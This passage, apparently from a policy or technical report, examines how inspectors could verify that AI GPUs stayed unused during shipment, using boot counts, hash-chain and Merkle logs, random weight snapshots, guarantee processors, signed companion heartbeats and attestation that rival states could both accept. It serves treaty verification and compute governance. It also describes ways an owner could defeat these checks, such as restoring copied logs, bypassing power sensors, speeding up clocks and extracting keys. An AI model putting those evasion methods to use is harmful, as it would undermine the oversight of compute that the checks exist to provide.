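If the keys are on the server's disk, the owner can copy A(41) and the 40-entry log, carry out the hidden run, and then restore both. Ma and Tsudik's design combines the signatures of all entries into one and erases the separate signatures. This stops an intruder from removing the newest entries, but it would not stop an owner who copied the whole disk on day 0.

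The changing key is more useful inside the chip, if the owner can neither read it nor restore an old one. The inspector sends a nonce, and the chip computes a tag for it with its current key, which proves where the log ends. If the chip stayed off in transit, the receipt boot has changed its key from A(41) to A(42). If the hidden run added one entry, the chip holds A(43) and has already erased A(42), so it can't compute the tag the inspector expects.

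A verifier who knows the starting key could also forge a log that incriminates the owner. Ma and Tsudik describe a later version by Jason Holt that uses public-key signatures, so a verifier can check entries but not create them.

Delivering the anchor to the verifier is easy by comparison. Schneier and Kelsey suggest sending the opening messages on diskettes by courier, or reading about 22 digits over the telephone. They also propose that machines record each other's latest chain values, which makes it harder to rewrite any one log. If all the machines were in the same truck, the owner could roll them back together, so at least one would have to be outside the owner's control.

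### Merkle trees and public logs

An inspector can check every entry in one GPU's log, but a registry for many GPUs would soon be too large to check this way. If 100,000 GPUs each started once a day, the registry would gain 36.5 million entries a year. If it used a hash chain, an auditor would have to examine every entry between two anchors.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log that uses a Merkle tree instead of a hash chain. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Proving that an entry is in a log of 80 million entries might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, whereas the paper's prototype needs about 3 kilobytes.

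A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the entries of an older one, in the same order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. Call the hashes of the entries L0 to L6, and let L01 be the hash of L0 and L1 together, L456 the hash that covers the last three, and so on. The auditor has both roots, and the log supplies four hashes: L01, L2, L3 and L456. Leaving out the prefix bytes that distinguish entries from pairs, the auditor then:

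1. Computes H(L01 || L2) and checks that it equals the old root.
2. Computes L23 = H(L2 || L3) and L0123 = H(L01 || L23).
3. Computes H(L0123 || L456) and checks that it equals the new root.

The same L01 and L2 go into computing both roots, so the first three entries have not changed. For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 36.5 million entries, that is at most 27 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

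These proofs compare only the roots the auditor has seen. Crosby and Wallach describe a dishonest log keeper who rolls the log back, adds different entries and abandons the old branch. Auditors can catch this if one has a root from the abandoned branch. But nobody outside sees the root after a hidden run during the shipment, so the owner can roll the log back to 40 entries, let the receipt boot add entry 41, and supply a valid consistency proof from the dispatch root to the receipt root.

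Crosby and Wallach prefer frequent audits to tamper-resistant hardware, because the hardware must withstand an attacker with complete physical access. Audits rest on simpler assumptions, but a GPU in a crate with no network connection can't be audited until it arrives, so a log on the GPU has to rely on tamper-resistant hardware.

Certificate Transparency, described by Laurie and colleagues, deals with a related problem on the web. Certification authorities issue certificates that vouch for the identity of websites, and public logs let anyone look for certificates issued by mistake or in bad faith. The intent is for browsers and other clients to eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, so authorities would have to log any certificate they want clients to accept.

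According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company maintains an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in Private Cloud Compute, the service that processes AI requests from its devices. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple uses the ledger to track each physical component independently of Google's own attestation. An inspectorate could use a similar ledger to confirm which GPU had arrived. But because the ledger only lists hardware, it would not record someone booting a listed GPU in a warehouse.

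Certificate Transparency can force a certificate to be logged because browsers can reject unlogged certificates, which makes them useless. An owner who secretly trains a model doesn't need anyone else to accept the GPU's work, so to force a log entry, the chip itself would have to be unable to run the training until the entry existed.

### No work until the entry exists

The chip could enforce this rule with its own storage. Its fixed boot code would extend the hash chain before loading any other firmware, just as it could increment a boot counter. This works without a network, but the evidence depends on memory that is in the owner's possession for two weeks.

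Alternatively, the chip could require confirmation from a server that the verifier controls:

1. The chip draws a nonce and sends a signed request to start work.
2. The server adds the request to its log.
3. The server returns a signed acknowledgment containing the nonce.
4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, and only then accepts jobs.

The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old acknowledgment. Without a connection, the chip would never reach step 4. The owner also couldn't remove entries from the end of the log, because the verifier keeps the log. An empty log would be strong evidence that the chip did no work, provided the owner had not defeated the hardware.

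The acknowledgment should expire, so that the owner can't obtain one for a legitimate test and then leave the chip on. If it lasted 24 hours, a ten-day run would leave about ten entries, and the inspector could estimate from them how long the chip had been on.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes offline licensing, in which a chip operates only if it holds a valid license, and the license can reach the chip without a live connection. If the old license expired at dispatch and the verifier issued no new one until receipt, the list of issued licenses would serve as the log.

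### Shavit's random snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes logging for a different purpose, which is to check whether an owner has used a large stock of AI chips to train a forbidden model. Firmware on each chip would interrupt its work at random moments and do the following:

1. Briefly freeze the chip.
2. Copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model's weights are spread over many chips.
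3. Hash the copy.
4. Save the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. If the chip uses a server, it can't resume until the server acknowledges receipt.

An inspector who finds the hash can require the owner to produce matching weights and a record of the training that led to them, though the hash alone reveals nothing useful about the weights. Snapshots have to happen at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one.

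In his calculations, Shavit uses an average rate f of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. The snapshots follow a Poisson process, which means that one is equally likely at every moment, whenever the last one occurred. The probability that a chip takes at least one snapshot during a run of T days is:

P = 1 − e^(−fT)

For a three-day run, this is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. A log with no snapshot would lower a 5% suspicion only to about 3.8%.

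| Hidden run on one chip | 0.1 snapshots a day | 1 snapshot a day | Forced entry at every boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 4% | Near 100% |
| 3 days | 26% | 95% | Near 100% |
| 10 days | 63% | Over 99.9% | Near 100% |

The last column assumes that the run begins with a boot and that the owner can't bypass or erase the entry.

Shavit designed the lower rate for large training runs. If 16 H100s train for 7.3 days, together they take about 12 snapshots, and the chance that they take none is less than 1 in 100,000. The inspector would have to read all 16 chips to get those odds, because each chip has only a 52% chance of holding a snapshot.

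In a large consignment, an inspector can detect use by reading only a sample of the GPUs. Suppose the owner ships 835 GPUs and uses all of them for ten days. Each has a 63% chance of holding a snapshot, so an inspector who reads five at random has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. If the owner uses only a tenth of the GPUs, the inspector needs to read about 71 for a 99% chance. If every boot forced a log entry, every used GPU would hold evidence, and the inspector would need to read only about 44.

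A snapshot can also help show what the chip was doing, which a boot entry can't. At Shavit's rate, a ten-minute test has less than a 0.1% chance of leaving a snapshot, so innocent tests would rarely cause an inquiry. A chip could use both methods, with the boot entry showing that it started.

If the chip required an acknowledgment only after each snapshot, an owner who ran one GPU offline for three days would have a 74% chance of finishing before the first snapshot. If the GPU did freeze, the owner could cut the power, restart it and resume from a saved copy of the model. To prevent this, the chip would have to save the unacknowledged hash permanently, or request an acknowledgment before it began any work.

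Firmware can't easily tell which part of memory holds weights, or whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate, so Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt for now. These two difficulties wouldn't arise during a shipment. A chip in transit isn't supposed to run anything, so its firmware could log every job without having to identify it.

### What a guarantee processor could state

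Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would put a second, secure processor alongside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls it a guarantee processor and says it would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behavior.

An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes parts that could support a claim that a chip stayed dormant, including an interlock that would require instructions to pass through the secure processor before reaching the AI chip. The secure processor could then log each program before letting it through. This would record a new job on a GPU that was already running, which a boot entry would not.

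The memo also includes a real-time clock protected against tampering. With the clock and the interlock, the processor could sign a statement that no program reached the AI chip between 2 p.m. on day 0 and 9 a.m. on day 14. The inspector would compare the start time with the dispatch record and send a nonce to ensure the statement was new.

If a program did run, the processor might be able to report how much computing it did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists workload size and operating hours among the quantities that hardware could report without revealing the work. An owner could then prove that a repair test was too small to matter, even though the chip had started.

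At dispatch, the processor could usefully commit to blocking every program until the inspectors at site B supplied a signed release. The inspectors would still want the record on arrival, in case the block had failed.

The clock and tamper detection need power throughout the trip. The memo suggests batteries or power supplied during shipment, as with refrigerated goods. The secure processor would therefore be on while the AI chip was off, and an agreement would have to apply the term "dormancy" only to the AI chip.

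The memo's most drastic option is a device that permanently disables the chip if power fails, so that an attacker can't bypass the protections by draining the battery. But a flat battery could also destroy an expensive GPU whose owner had done nothing wrong. To help prove the chip stayed off, the processor would only need to record that the clock had stopped, so that the inspector could treat the interval as unverified and investigate.

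These designs were far from finished when they were described. The memo rated the components from 2 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale and aimed for at least 7. Aarne and Petrie expected that the first versions might be improvised for particular chips and might not satisfy rival states.

### What it would cost

Changing the firmware would probably be cheapest, because it could work on some existing chips. Shavit cites NVIDIA's use of firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs as a precedent. But if NVIDIA had already signed versions without logging, an owner could install one for the hidden run and restore the newer version before the inspection. The chip would need protection against such rollbacks, and inspectors would have to confirm at dispatch that the logging version was installed. Shavit notes that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked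 the necessary security features, and that manufacturers might not be able to add them.

A log that the boot code writes before any firmware runs would require new silicon, as would a guarantee processor built into the chip. Aarne and Petrie consider a design with duplicate security components and suggest that raising the overhead from 5% to 10% would not rule it out. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

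Requiring a server's acknowledgment would make ordinary work depend on a network connection. If the server were available 99.9% of the time, no chip could start for nearly nine hours a year. Random snapshots could interrupt large training runs more often. With 10,000 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the server would have to acknowledge a snapshot about every 86 seconds. A ten-minute outage would freeze about seven chips, and the rest of a synchronized run might have to wait for them.

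The server's operator could also stop a rival's chips by withholding acknowledgments. Storing the entries on the chip avoids this, and Shavit recommends it for data centers with no outside connection.

The on-chip log also protects the owner's privacy better. If a server acknowledges every start, its operator can see when each chip is in use, and over time could work out how much computing capacity an owner has and when a large project begins. With an on-chip log, the inspector needs only the latest hash at dispatch and at receipt, plus any entries in between. If the chip stayed off, the only new entry would be the inspector's own boot, and the owner would reveal nothing about earlier work.

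## Can regular signals during shipment cover the interval?

The owner holds the boot counts and on-chip logs for two weeks, and nobody else reads them until the crate reaches site B. An inspectorate could also collect evidence during the journey by having a device in the crate send it a signed message every few minutes, with a serial number and the time. Unlike an ordinary attestation log, which is empty if the chip stays off, this log should contain every scheduled message. A missing message would count against the owner, and the inspectorate could ask about it while the truck is still on the road.

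The GPU has to stay off, so a companion would send the signals instead. This is a small battery-powered device attached to the GPU's board, its server or the crate. An inspectorate could fit one to GPUs already in use, including those that don't sign a boot count.

### What a companion can sense

A companion on the GPU's power connector could detect any voltage there. It would record the GPU running in another server, which the original server's TPM would not, and its clock would distinguish a five-minute customs test from ten days of training. A companion on the crate would detect only opening, movement or a change in temperature.

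Nuclear inspectors already use similar devices. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), an overview of inspection equipment, describes a radio seal called the T-1 that monitors a loop of optical fiber, its own case, motion, temperature and battery voltage. It also has spare inputs that could take a power sensor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses an electronic seal that sends pulses of light through a fiber loop and records when someone opens the loop and how long it stays open.

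An owner could work around these sensors. Wires soldered to the board behind the connector might power the GPU while the companion reads zero volts. The owner could also cut through the back of the crate and leave the seal on the lid intact. Sandia National Laboratories warns that the container matters as much as the seal, and that container security still gets too little attention. Threading the fiber loop through the board and its heat sink would make removal harder. The companion also can't identify the GPU it is attached to, so inspectors have to check that.

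The monitoring device should check the connector for voltage continuously. If it took only a momentary reading every 10 minutes, the owner could switch the GPU off just before each reading and on again just after. If each restart took five minutes, about half of each interval would still be available for training. A circuit that stays set once any voltage appears would prevent this, because the next message would show that voltage had appeared.

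### Measurements on a schedule

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe small devices that measure their own memory on a schedule and keep the results until a verifier collects them. Like RATA, the design is meant to catch malware that comes and goes between two checks. At time t, the device records

M(t) = (t, H(memory), MAC(t, H(memory)))

Each record ends with a message authentication code, computed with a key that only protected code can read. The records are kept in ordinary storage, so malware can delete or reorder them, but it can't forge replacements without the key. The verifier knows the schedule, so a missing record is a sign of tampering.

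A companion could treat its sensor readings the same way. If each record used 8 bytes for the time, 32 for the hash and 32 for the code, one record every 10 minutes for 14 days would take about 145 kilobytes.

ERASMUS misses anything that starts and ends between two measurements. Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals, drawn from a random-number generator seeded with the secret key, so that malware can't predict the next one. The device also needs a clock that software can't change. Otherwise malware could delete the measurement that recorded it, erase itself, and set the clock back so that the device took a clean measurement with the same timestamp.

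The processing time and added hardware look manageable for a companion. An 8-megahertz processor took 7 seconds to measure 10 kilobytes of memory, so measuring every 10 minutes would take about 1.2% of its time. A 1-gigahertz board took 285.6 milliseconds to measure 10 megabytes and 0.015 milliseconds to hand over stored records. The smaller prototype needed 13% more hardware registers and 14% more logic than the unmodified processor. But ERASMUS assumes an attacker who works through software, whereas the owner of a shipment can take the companion apart.

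### Absence as a sign of tampering

Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), in *DARPA*, deal with physical attacks. (The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks and has nothing to do with the US defense agency.) To extract a key from a chip, an attacker usually has to strip its packaging and probe the circuits inside, which takes the device out of service for anywhere from several hours to weeks. If the device normally sends a "heartbeat" more often than that, the attack will make it miss at least one. The protocol works as follows:

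1. At each interval, every device sends its neighbors an authenticated message containing the time.
2. The neighbors check the message, log it and pass it on.
3. A device that hears nothing from a peer within the allowed time logs that peer as absent.
4. The verifier later collects the logs and looks for absences.

The longest absence that can go unnoticed is the interval between heartbeats, plus twice the largest difference between two clocks, plus the longest transmission time. If heartbeats are 10 minutes apart, clocks differ by at most 5 seconds and transmission takes at most 20 seconds, the longest unnoticed absence is 10 minutes 30 seconds. Heartbeats during a shipment would therefore cut the time someone has to take a companion apart unnoticed from two weeks to minutes.

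The guarantee depends on a network that stays connected and on at least one device that the attacker never captures. If a hundred crates reported only to one another, the owner could capture them all, and Ibrahim and colleagues consider that case impossible to defend against. At least one receiver therefore has to be out of the owner's reach, such as a server at the inspectorate.

They also exclude attacks that work out a key from a running device's power use or radio emissions, because they expect somebody to notice the bulky equipment these attacks need close to the device. But nobody would report that equipment in the owner's warehouse.

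Like ERASMUS, DARPA requires a clock that software can't change, but it doesn't require the clock to resist physical tampering. An owner who could speed up a companion's clock could make the companion sign two weeks of clean messages in an afternoon, then release them on schedule while the GPU trained elsewhere. The inspectorate could prevent this by answering each message with a nonce that the next message must contain.

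In simulations with 1,000 devices and slow radio links (20 kilobits per second), one round of heartbeats took about 13 seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues accept false alarms from broken devices and lost messages because their priority is never to miss an attack. An inspectorate that has to stop a truck at every alarm would need to limit false alarms.

### How nuclear inspectors treat a gap

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with remote monitoring. According to Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), the US arms control agency's RECOVER system reported the status of seals and cameras over commercial telephone lines, and trials around the world showed that this was feasible.

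Newer equipment sends "state-of-health" messages, which report whether a device is working and whether anyone has tampered with it. Schoeneman's *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies* describes sensors developed at Sandia that typically send two of these messages a day, plus an immediate alert if something happens. Each sensor signs and stores its messages before forwarding them. If a message is lost on the way, the inspectorate can request it from the sensor's memory, even years later. Schoeneman wants complete data because any gap will "cast doubts about the conditions of collection."

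A gap in the signals is not in itself a violation. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that an anomaly in a seal or camera record does not necessarily mean that someone has removed nuclear material. The IAEA settles whether any is missing by verifying the material itself. For example, if a seal on a uranium container fails, inspectors can measure the uranium again.

They can't do this with a GPU, because training doesn't use up anything that people can weigh or count. The closest equivalent would be a boot count or a total of powered-on time stored in the GPU, which would remain after the companion failed.

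A dispute over cameras at an Iranian centrifuge workshop is a closer parallel, because the cameras were recording activity. Bloomberg (2021) reported that inspectors found one camera destroyed and its recording unit and data storage missing. Inspecting the workshop afterward could not replace the footage, and the IAEA's director general wrote that the agency was "not in a position to recover continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that inspectors rely on between visits.

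The IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures to nuclear material that is difficult to verify again. AI chips are also difficult to verify again, so a companion device would be a poor choice as the only evidence. If the GPU also signs a boot count, the inspector still has something to check when the companion's battery dies.

### Choosing the interval

Sandia's overview says that the time between a surveillance camera's pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material. Losing one message from a companion that senses continuously does not by itself help the owner, because the next message reports everything the sensors registered in between. The danger is an attack that also stops the companion from recording. Twenty minutes is too short to train much, but it might be long enough to move a disabled companion to a dummy board, where it would send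 clean messages for the next ten days. The interval between messages therefore has to be shorter than the fastest such attack, and only tests on the actual device could establish how long that attack takes.

Shorter intervals mean more messages that can go missing. Suppose the companion sends one message every 10 minutes, or 2,016 in 14 days, and each has a 0.1% chance of being lost, independently of the others. The probability that an honest shipment loses at least one is:

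1 − 0.999^2016 ≈ 87%

If every missing message led to an inquiry, almost nine in ten honest owners would face one. If an inquiry required two consecutive losses, that share would fall to about 2,015 × 0.001², or 0.2%, but the inspectorate would have to accept gaps of up to 20 minutes between the messages it receives.

| Interval | Messages in 14 days | At least one loss | Two losses in a row | Longest gap without an alarm |
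|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20,160 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2,016 | 87% | 0.2% | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 336 | 29% | 0.03% | 2 hours |
| 12 hours | 28 | 3% | 0.003% | 24 hours |

The last row corresponds to two state-of-health messages a day. That rate may be enough for a seal in a storage hall under other surveillance, but it would give a shipment's owner up to a day alone with the companion.

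These figures are for one companion. In a consignment of 100 servers, each with its own companion, about 18% of honest trips would set off at least one alarm under the two-loss rule. A worse radio link would also change the choice of rule. If it lost 1% of messages, even one companion would raise a false alarm on about 18% of trips. Waiting for three consecutive losses would bring that back to 0.2% but lengthen the longest gap to 30 minutes.

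An owner who can block the signal could also suppress every second message and never lose two in a row. A limit on total losses would stop this. At a loss rate of 0.1%, a shipment no one interferes with loses two messages on average. An alarm at the tenth loss would go off by mistake in only about one in 20,000 such shipments, and it would limit the owner to nine gaps of 20 minutes.

Battery life should not be the main obstacle. Sandia's overview gives a battery life of 4 to 5 years for one type of radio seal. At two messages a day, four years is about 2,900 messages, more than the companion needs for the whole trip. But those seals transmit only to a nearby collector, and a satellite transmitter would use more power.

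### Flights, sea crossings and late messages

The calculation assumes independent losses, which is unrealistic for a crate on a ship or an aircraft. If the carrier requires transmitters to be off during an 11-hour flight, the companion misses 66 messages in a row. Suppose one shipment in 33 includes such a flight and no other messages go missing. The average loss rate is still 0.1%, but every shipment with such a flight sets off the two-loss alarm. The false-alarm rate is then 3%, about 15 times the 0.2% calculated above. An inspectorate would need loss records from the routes it uses, including how long each gap lasts.

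The companion can go on signing during the flight and deliver the 66 stored messages after landing. Their serial numbers would show whether any were missing, and each could include a hash of the one before. But late messages are weaker evidence than punctual ones, because the inspectorate would be relying for 11 hours on an ordinary log in the owner's possession. The owner may have had the companion for all of that time, and the quickest invasive attacks take only several hours. An owner who extracted the key before landing could sign 66 clean messages. The companion also couldn't receive nonces during the flight, so a tampered clock would be harder to notice.

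An agreement could list the permitted silences in advance, with the flight number and expected times, so that an owner couldn't blame bad reception for an unplanned one. The inspectorate could then ask whether anyone could have run the chips during each silence. Anyone is unlikely to be able to power a hundred servers in an aircraft's cargo hold during a flight. A container ship is harder to rule out because it spends days or weeks at sea and already supplies electricity to refrigerated containers. A receiver in the ship's hold, wired to an antenna on deck, could allow the messages to continue during the voyage, but the shipping line would have to agree to carry it.

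## Whose signature could rival states accept?

Boot counts, on-chip logs and a companion's messages all reach the inspector as signed data. A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not who else has that key or whether the signed data is true. The inspector may work for one government while the chip's maker answers to its rival.

Suppose NVIDIA has added a signed boot count to its GPUs under an agreement. As before, the count is 41 at dispatch and should be 42 when the chip reports at site B, so 43 would reveal a hidden start. The inspector has to believe five things before treating 42 as proof that the chip stayed off in transit.

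| What the inspector must believe | How it could be false | False conclusion that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The private key never left the chip | The maker kept a copy, or the owner extracted one | The GPU stayed off, when in fact somebody signed "42" with the copy |
| The maker certified only real chips | The maker certified a key that belongs to a computer program | The GPU stayed off, although no GPU produced the report |
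| The firmware reports the true count | A bug or hidden function makes it report 42 after a hidden run | The GPU stayed off, although its real count is 43 |
| The report comes from the chip on the table | Another GPU answers the request | The GPU on the table stayed off, when only the other one did |
| The revocation service is honest | It lists a stolen key as valid, or cancels a good one | A forged report is genuine, or an honest owner's report is worthless |

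### Who gains when a belief fails

The same weaknesses could make an honest owner look guilty. Someone with a copy of the key could sign "43", and rigged firmware could record a start that never happened. If a US company ships NVIDIA GPUs and China sends the inspectors, China would worry that NVIDIA might help the company hide a run. If a Chinese company ships the GPUs and the US inspects them, the company would worry that NVIDIA might help frame it. With a Chinese-made chip, the worries would be reversed.

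Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of this technology to accept. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. NVIDIA says it destroys every other copy of a GPU's private key, but a foreign government can't confirm that.

Inspectors can rely less on the maker by recording the GPU's public identity key at dispatch. If NVIDIA certified a false key during transit, that key wouldn't match the recorded one. This precaution fails if NVIDIA kept a copy of the original private key, or if the recorded key was false from the start.

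The owner might also obtain the key. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a server can defeat some attestation systems, and Intel and AMD responded that their products' protections don't cover such attacks. That answer may satisfy a company renting servers in a guarded building, but in a shipment the party under inspection has physical access to the hardware.

The revocation service poses a different problem because NVIDIA runs it for its own GPUs. The two states could agree to use the list of revoked certificates as it stood at dispatch, so that nobody could cancel an honest owner's certificate during the trip. But the inspectors would miss a theft that NVIDIA discovered on day 5. It would be safer to investigate any revocation during transit without presuming who is at fault.

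### Tying a report to the chip on the table

An attestation report identifies a key, and the inspector has to connect that key to a physical chip. If the GPU is in the owner's server, software on the server could forward the inspector's request to a GPU in another building and return that GPU's response, which would have a valid nonce and signature.

Measuring response time would work poorly for detecting whether an attestation report took a detour through another server, because signing a report takes much longer than a few microseconds and the normal variation could hide a short detour. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, discusses timing the answers to questions about the contents of a machine's memory. Reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds,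 so a nearby probe could in principle detect the difference. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet demonstrated this between servers.

It would be simpler to put the GPU in the inspectors' own computer, with no network connection. The inspectors could also choose on the spot how many times to restart it. After three restarts, the count should rise by three. If reports keep arriving while the card has no power, another GPU is producing them.

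The inspectors also need to know that this is the same chip they saw at site A. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction with unique, hard-to-copy identifiers, alongside inspections and cameras. A mark on the outside of the package may not be enough, because someone could replace the silicon inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists this among known supply-chain attacks.

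A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips. Deriving the key from that output could tie it to one piece of silicon, and the maker would no longer have to create the key and burn it in. However, somebody still has to certify the chip's public key, and Cankaya would not rely on PUFs or seals as the only defense.

### The case for using the chip's own evidence

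On-chip evidence is attractive despite these problems because it could cover very many chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise external monitoring might need a sensor or network tap for every data-center AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. A signed boot count would travel with each GPU, and software could check thousands of reports.

The other main argument is privacy. Gloria Z points out that companies already sell AI services that let customers use attestation to check that the operator can't read their data. An auditor could request the same reports without seeing the data, and commercial demand would fund much of the development. As with on-chip logs, checking a shipment would expose especially little private information.

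Baker and colleagues count on-chip features as one of six layers of verification, each meant to provide assurance largely independently of the others. They designed the layers for large-scale computing, but most could be of some use during a shipment.

| Layer | What it examines | Possible use for a GPU in transit |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip's own records | A boot count or log, if the chip has one |
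| Network taps | Data passing between chips | None, unless the chip is on a monitored network |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | A companion that senses power |
| Whistleblower programs | Disclosures by staff | A technician reports that somebody unpacked the servers |
| Interviews | Staff members' accounts | Drivers and warehouse workers contradict each other |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | An agency learns of the undeclared server hall |

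According to Baker and colleagues, the on-chip layer offers the clearest view of what a chip does but has severe security problems. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel TPM in 2020 despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Flaws in finished silicon are usually permanent, and by their estimate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

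Verification layers that depend on people, such as interviews and whistleblowers, could also expose attempts to corrupt a chip. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. An owner who plugs in one diverted server needs far fewer accomplices, so these layers would be less likely to reveal a small hidden run.

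### Designs that trust no processor

Some researchers try to avoid having to decide whose chip to trust. Cankaya argues that the field should put little effort into building complex processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged by altering only the chemical doping of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya writes that in three decades of work on nuclear treaties, researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips.

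The design by Cankaya and colleagues instead monitors the connection between a data center and the outside world:

1. A gateway device removes places where traffic could carry hidden messages, such as unused choices in packet headers.
2. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A passive splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The owner recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaking out.
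4. The verifier can later pick some hashes and demand the original data, which a secure facility checks against the owner's account of the work.

The splitter is a piece of glass fiber with no software, so both sides can inspect it. Cankaya's overview applies the same idea to the secure facility. It proposes at least three separate computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, which must agree before any result leaves.

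Neither design can show that a GPU in a truck stayed off. Both assume a guarded building where all communications pass through monitored links, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computing from their scope. The designs don't directly stop a hidden job, but their taps make it hard to get the results out. A GPU in an undeclared warehouse can avoid those taps by sending its results over any connection the owner chooses.

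The overview includes a memory wipe that could help on arrival. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then checks random samples of it. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. The wipe would stop the owner from carrying a newly trained model into the monitored site on the server's drives, though the owner could already have sent the model elsewhere.

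The preference for simple parts applies better here. A crate could contain an indicator that needs no key or signature and changes permanently when current reaches the GPU's power connector. The owner might replace or bypass it, as they might a companion, so inspectors would need to recognize the original indicator and examine the board.

Cankaya also questions whether verification has to be perfect. If q is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating, a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has no reason to cheat when:

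q × C > G

If exposure would hurt a state ten times as much as the hidden run would help it, any detection rate above 10% would be enough to deter it. But the state can rehearse an attack on identical equipment and use it only when it expects to succeed. It may also blame a mismatch on a fault, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation that can distinguish technical errors from malice.

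### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a GPU that the company designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and argued that chips should not have kill switches.

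A boot count should be easier to accept than a kill switch, because it gives nobody control over the GPU. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules. For chips that need a license to run, they describe having a known set of the owner's own chips approve the licenses, so that the verifier can see each approval but can't refuse it. China would still have to believe that the firmware only counted boots, and NVIDIA's denial can't establish that.

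The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act. Under the bill, companies that make advanced AI chips would have to keep track of where the chips are and tell the government about any that they think prohibited users have obtained, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the GPUs.

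The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. A US lawmaker therefore got only a spoken assurance about what NVIDIA's chips could do, and a Chinese inspector would probably get less.

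In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

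Location signals would be of little use for a dormant GPU, because it would have to be on to send them. The law could also make NVIDIA's signature harder for China to accept, because NVIDIA certifies the GPUs and would be legally required to report suspicions about them to the US government.

China may also come to rely less on NVIDIA. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US officials had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. None had shipped as of May, and NVIDIA later said it had halted shipments of its H200 GPU to China. If Chinese companies use domestic chips instead, US inspectors will have to decide whether to accept a Chinese maker's signature.

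### Firmware that both sides inspect

Two states could review the firmware's source code together, compile it separately and compare the resulting hashes with the measurement in the GPU's report. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still uncommon. NVIDIA would also have to show its closed firmware to a foreign government, which might find flaws and keep them secret.

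The review would support only the conclusion that the firmware reports truthfully. It would not show whether someone had copied a key. The inspectors would have to check the boot code separately, because that code produces the measurement and is fixed in the silicon.

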